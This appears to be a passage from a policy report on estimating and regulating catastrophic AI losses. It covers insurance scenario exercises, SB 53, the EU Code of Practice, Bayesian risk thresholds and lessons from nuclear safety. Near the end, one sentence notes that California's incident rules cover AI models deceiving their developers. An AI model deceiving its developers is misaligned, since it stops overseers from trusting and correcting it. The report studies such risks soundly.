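Experts can picture another NotPetya, but some harms have no precedent. For these, Carpenter and colleagues propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group invent detailed catastrophes and another estimate their probability and cost. They divide possible events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has thought of. Each round of the exercise adds imagined events, which makes the list of scenarios used to build the curve more complete.

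Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would make the estimates, working independently of the people who write the scenarios. This separation is sensible because anyone who has spent weeks on a scenario is likely to find it convincing. Carpenter and colleagues also want the scenarios to be rich in detail about causes and possible countermeasures. Such detail helps planners but could mislead underwriters, because readers often find a vivid scenario easier to believe than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

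The authors expect the process to calm some fears and raise others, because an underwriter can give an implausible catastrophe a very low probability. This works only if underwriters can judge such probabilities. They have long experience of what a fire or a week without power costs a business, but no experience of how often an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon.

### The terrorism data call

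The US government already runs this type of exercise for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer certain businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb with radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind speed. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar "data call" for AI catastrophes.

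In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware against a large cloud provider, which needs up to a week to restore service. Insurers estimate their losses, including property damage and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay.

Insurers have had to take part since 2017, unless they earn less than $10m from the relevant types of policy, and at least 90% of them respond. Estimates suggest more than 700 companies took part in 2017. By comparison, 57 underwriting firms joined the scenario exercises of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023. The programme costs the government $4m to $7m a year. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, which released a large amount of radioactive material, total losses exceeded $240bn.

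That $240bn has no probability attached, so it cannot be plotted on an exceedance curve. Such an attack would add $240m to the expected annual loss if it happened once in a thousand years on average, but only $240,000 if it happened once in a million years. In the data call, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, insurers have to report only the losses. An AI version that copied it exactly would therefore lack the probabilities that *Dark Speculation* says underwriters should provide.

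Even a probability for the scenario would not be enough to place it on a curve, because a crash at those coordinates combined with that particular cyberattack is almost certain never to happen. An analyst would have to treat the scenario as an example of a wider class of attacks, estimate how often any of them might occur, and add every other kind of event that could cost as much.

Earlier scenarios for cyberattacks have the same limitation, because they assume that the attack has already happened. Fortune (2017) reported an estimate by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence that a major attack on cloud services would cost about $53bn on average and perhaps as much as $121bn. Security Boulevard (2019) described a stress test called "Bashe", in which contagious ransomware costs the world economy almost $200bn.

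Still, a government can use the estimated losses to see how large a bill it might face, and an insurer can use them to check whether it could survive the event. But insured losses are only part of the total, and an insurer that excludes AI from its policies could truthfully say that an AI catastrophe would cost it little.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and that one disaster could set off others, so an exercise large enough to cover it might look nothing like the one for terrorism. They answer that much of the damage would be familiar, since a biological attack or a huge power cut costs about the same whether or not AI was involved. This is their best argument, but it is weaker for a chain of disasters, which may do much more damage together than the same disasters would separately. They also recall that people considered terrorism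 uninsurable in late 2001 and that a thriving market now exists. However, a government guarantee backs that market. Finally, they argue that any policy for frontier AI will have to grow with the technology, and that this one is cheap to try.

They also claim that the discipline of underwriting would reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. It is hard to see how, if insurers never have to say how plausible a scenario is. Asking them would take little effort, and the answers would at least show how far insurers disagree.

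### CyberCube's framework

Insurers also need to know which of their policies would pay for a given loss. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, September 2026), a report from the analytics firm CyberCube, sorts AI losses into six types of event. One type is false or biased output that people act on, and another is physical damage. The type most relevant to the tail is supply-chain failure, such as a fault in one widely used AI model.

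*CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a grid in the report that sets the six families against eleven types of insurance policy. CyberCube left every square blank for each insurer to mark as covered, excluded or unclear. The dollar amounts in Hinton's account come from past cases, such as a $243m verdict against Tesla and a $25.6m fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues. He mentions no modelled losses or probabilities for any of the six families.

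## How loss estimates enter AI regulation, and whether they can be checked

Insurers that can't estimate their potential losses from AI can exclude it from their policies. Regulators don't have that option, and some now ask developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from their own models. So far, developers can describe that risk in words instead of giving numbers.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Signatories to the safety chapter, which is for the most capable models, agree to work out how a model could cause large-scale harm, estimate the probability and severity of that harm, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable.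 Their methods must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. The glossary doesn't name any method of risk modelling.

Under the Code, a developer can describe a risk as "moderate", or rate its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". It can also use a grid that pairs ranges of probability with ranges of damage in euros. A developer who filled in a probability for every range of damage would have a rough exceedance curve, as in the worm survey, but the Code does not require this.

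California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, specifies a loss size. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The law sets no probability, so developers have to decide for themselves whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material".

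The definition also excludes most of what researchers have modelled so far. It covers a cyberattack only if the AI model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas people carry out the attacks in all nine of SaferAI's scenarios. Because the $1bn has to come from one incident, a wave of ransomware attacks costing $0.8m each would not qualify, however many there were. A worm that caused $10bn in losses would exceed the threshold, but might not count if people wrote and released it with AI's help.

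### Capabilities and probable harm

Under SB 53, developers with revenue above $500m must publish a framework describing how they judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU Code must also define levels of risk by capability, and may add risk estimates. Companies were already using capability thresholds. In one version of OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "High" risk if it can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

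Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test for them before release without guessing how many criminals will use the model. But they don't indicate how much harm to expect, so a developer can't use them to tell whether a safeguard reduces the harm enough.

A rule about probable harm would need a loss size, a probability and a period. For example, it might cap the chance of AI causing an incident that costs $1bn or more at 1% a year. The regulator would then have to decide whether the limit applied to each AI model or to all of them together. If twenty models each had an independent 1% chance of causing such an incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident would be about 18%.

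The rule would also need to cover cases where nobody knows the true probability. In the invented example earlier, the analyst had two possible curves, which put the yearly chance of a $100bn event at 0.2% and 2%. Under a 1% limit, the first curve would pass, the second would fail, and the blended estimate of 1.1% would narrowly fail.

A limit at one loss size could also miss a dangerous change elsewhere on the curve. In the same example, a tenfold rise in the rate of the $100bn event barely raised the chance of losing $1bn or more. A second limit at $100bn would catch that increase.

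### The Berkeley proposal

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a way to set thresholds in terms of probability. It first reviews the cyber thresholds that companies had published. These generally contained no probabilities, and many relied on words like "meaningful" and "significant". Most companies also compared new models with earlier AI systems rather than with attackers who had no AI. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them can pass this test while the total risk keeps growing.

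A few companies had used numbers. The threshold set by Magic, an AI coding company, included a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws, and xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1bn in damage. OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity, but later dropped the figure.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian network that ends in a variable for the level of risk, with states such as "low" and "intolerable". Researchers would break a threshold down into measurable variables, then estimate each one from model tests, incident data and expert judgement. The network would update the probability that the risk was intolerable as new evidence came in.

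The case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and help attackers send more of them, but defenders can use AI too. The case study illustrates how to turn observations like these into variables, but does not propose a definitive threshold.

A small network with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose phishing losses have a 40% chance of becoming intolerable if a new AI model can write expert-quality messages and email filters are weak, an 8% chance if the model can write them but filters are strong, and a 2% chance if it can't write them. Before testing, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, and considers weak and strong filters equally likely. The overall chance of intolerable losses is then 8.6%. If tests show that the model has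 the ability, the chance rises to 24%. If the analyst then learns that filters are strong, it falls to 8%. A regulator with a 10% limit would intervene after the tests and could withdraw after learning that filters are strong, although the model would have crossed a capability threshold whether filters were strong or weak.

SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, so the two approaches differ mainly in what their networks contain. SaferAI models particular attacks step by step, keeps defences fixed and estimates a yearly loss in dollars. The Berkeley researchers include defences as variables and estimate the probability of crossing a threshold for "intolerable" outcomes. Someone would have to define that threshold in deaths or dollars before the probability could go on an exceedance curve, and Jackson and colleagues think society, not statisticians, should make that choice.

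Bayesian networks also grow quickly. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other over time.

### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI's researchers expect their first estimates to be wrong in places, but cite the history of nuclear power to argue that rough numbers can still be useful. The original case for reactor safety was that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through the barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, and they needed probabilities to do so.

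The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to estimate the probability of severe nuclear reactor accidents. Its analysts traced how one fault could lead to others and end in disaster, and estimated the probability of each step. The study drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings. That same year, a chain of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study had found that seemingly minor events like these contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on.

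The accident was good evidence that the study had identified the right causes, but weak evidence that its probabilities were accurate, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates. Still, the method remained in use, and the Commission later set numerical benchmarks, including a core damage rate below one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

That benchmark applies to reactor damage, not to deaths or financial losses. Touzet and colleagues explain that nuclear analysts estimate the release of radioactive material and the harm to the public in two further stages. An AI regulator could similarly limit the chance that a model enables a certain kind of attack, and leave the size of the losses to a separate estimate.

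The main objection to the comparison is that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, accept in their workshop paper that the older methods need significant adaptation for this reason. The objection is strongest for loss of control and entirely new kinds of attack, and weaker for ransomware, because criminals have been using much the same steps for years. The lists of reactor failures weren't complete either, and traditional analysis had struggled to predict an accident like Three Mile Island.

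Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with absolute requirements for certain unacceptable events. An aircraft, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. They suggest a similar combination for AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Absolute guarantees would cover the most severe risks.

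Nobody can yet provide those guarantees for today's most advanced systems, because developers train them rather than design them part by part and can't fully explain how they work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI. Even then, a guarantee would cover only the events someone had thought to specify, so it wouldn't rule out unlisted failures.

### Checking a model against events

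Counting disasters is a slow way to check an estimate of their probability. If a rule allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the true chance was below the limit. Confirming the nuclear benchmark in the same way would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. Nuclear analysts address this problem partly by testing components such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count.

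Estimates of losses from AI-aided cybercrime should be easiest to check for frequent attacks. An analyst could back-test a model by feeding it data from a past year and comparing its output with what happened. SaferAI's researchers consider this essential but had not done it when they published their models. The 22 experts at the workshop described several obstacles.

Incident reports are a biased sample, because developers tend to publicise their successes more than their failures. Many reports also leave out which AI tools the attackers used. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, so a model might fit one dataset well and another badly.

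Attributing losses to AI is harder still, because public trackers of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. An analyst could therefore test a model's estimate of total ransomware losses, but not its estimate of how much AI had added to them.

As hackers build AI into their ordinary work, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues think experiments with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure uplift. Such experiments can measure how much AI improves a novice's hacking, but not how many novices will turn to crime.

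Even with good data on each risk factor, modellers would not know how the factors are correlated. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n factors. SaferAI asked its human experts about ten factors in the ransomware scenario, so a full account of how they move together would require 45 more estimates at each level of AI capability. Most modellers instead assume that the factors are independent. This is hard to defend, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But adding poorly estimated correlations could make the results even less certain.

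The workshop participants suggested some partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones change the result most, and compare individual steps with the results of experiments on novice hackers. They can also build several models of the same risk. If the models give different damage estimates but rank the same safeguard first, a decision-maker can reasonably use that ranking, as long as the models are independent. Models that all use estimates from similar language models may produce the same ranking because they share the same errors. The participants were also uneasy about using AI to estimate the risks of AI.

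They also thought that many existing models may give only lower bounds on risk, because the chosen scenarios cover a fraction of what could go wrong. A lower bound can be enough to show that a risk is too high, but the EU Code requires developers to show that a risk is acceptable, which a lower bound can't do.

New reporting rules should help a little. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. But the definition covers mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophes and certain cases of AI models deceiving their developers, so ordinary ransomware won't appear. Signatories of the EU Code must report a wider range of incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, within two to 15 days. Those reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but outside researchers may never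 see them.

### Official use so far

SaferAI says it has begun working with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations develop their own risk models. Its researchers advise against using SaferAI's own figures without further validation. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly based a decision on a loss estimate of this kind.

Officials may have used such estimates in private. Signatories of the EU Code send their full risk reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In California, developers' assessments of risks from using their own models internally are exempt from public-records law.

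The AI Office could interpret "state of the art" to mean numerical models, and signatories would then have to build them. That interpretation would be difficult to justify today because the researchers who build these models don't agree on which method is best.

### Insurers' withdrawal

Many insurers are avoiding AI risks. Verisk's standard-forms unit has published wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to *The coverage gap*. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that this retreat could slow innovation and AI adoption, and proposes four policies to help build an AI insurance market in the United States.

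Insurers worry most about rare, very large losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company. But they can't price the risk that a fault in a widely used AI model leads to thousands of claims at once. Premiums could give developers a financial reason to be careful, but only if insurers can estimate such losses well enough to charge for them.

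AI developers have noticed the same gap. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company, its victims or the government would bear the losses beyond that capacity, and an exceedance curve drawn only from insured losses would leave those losses out.
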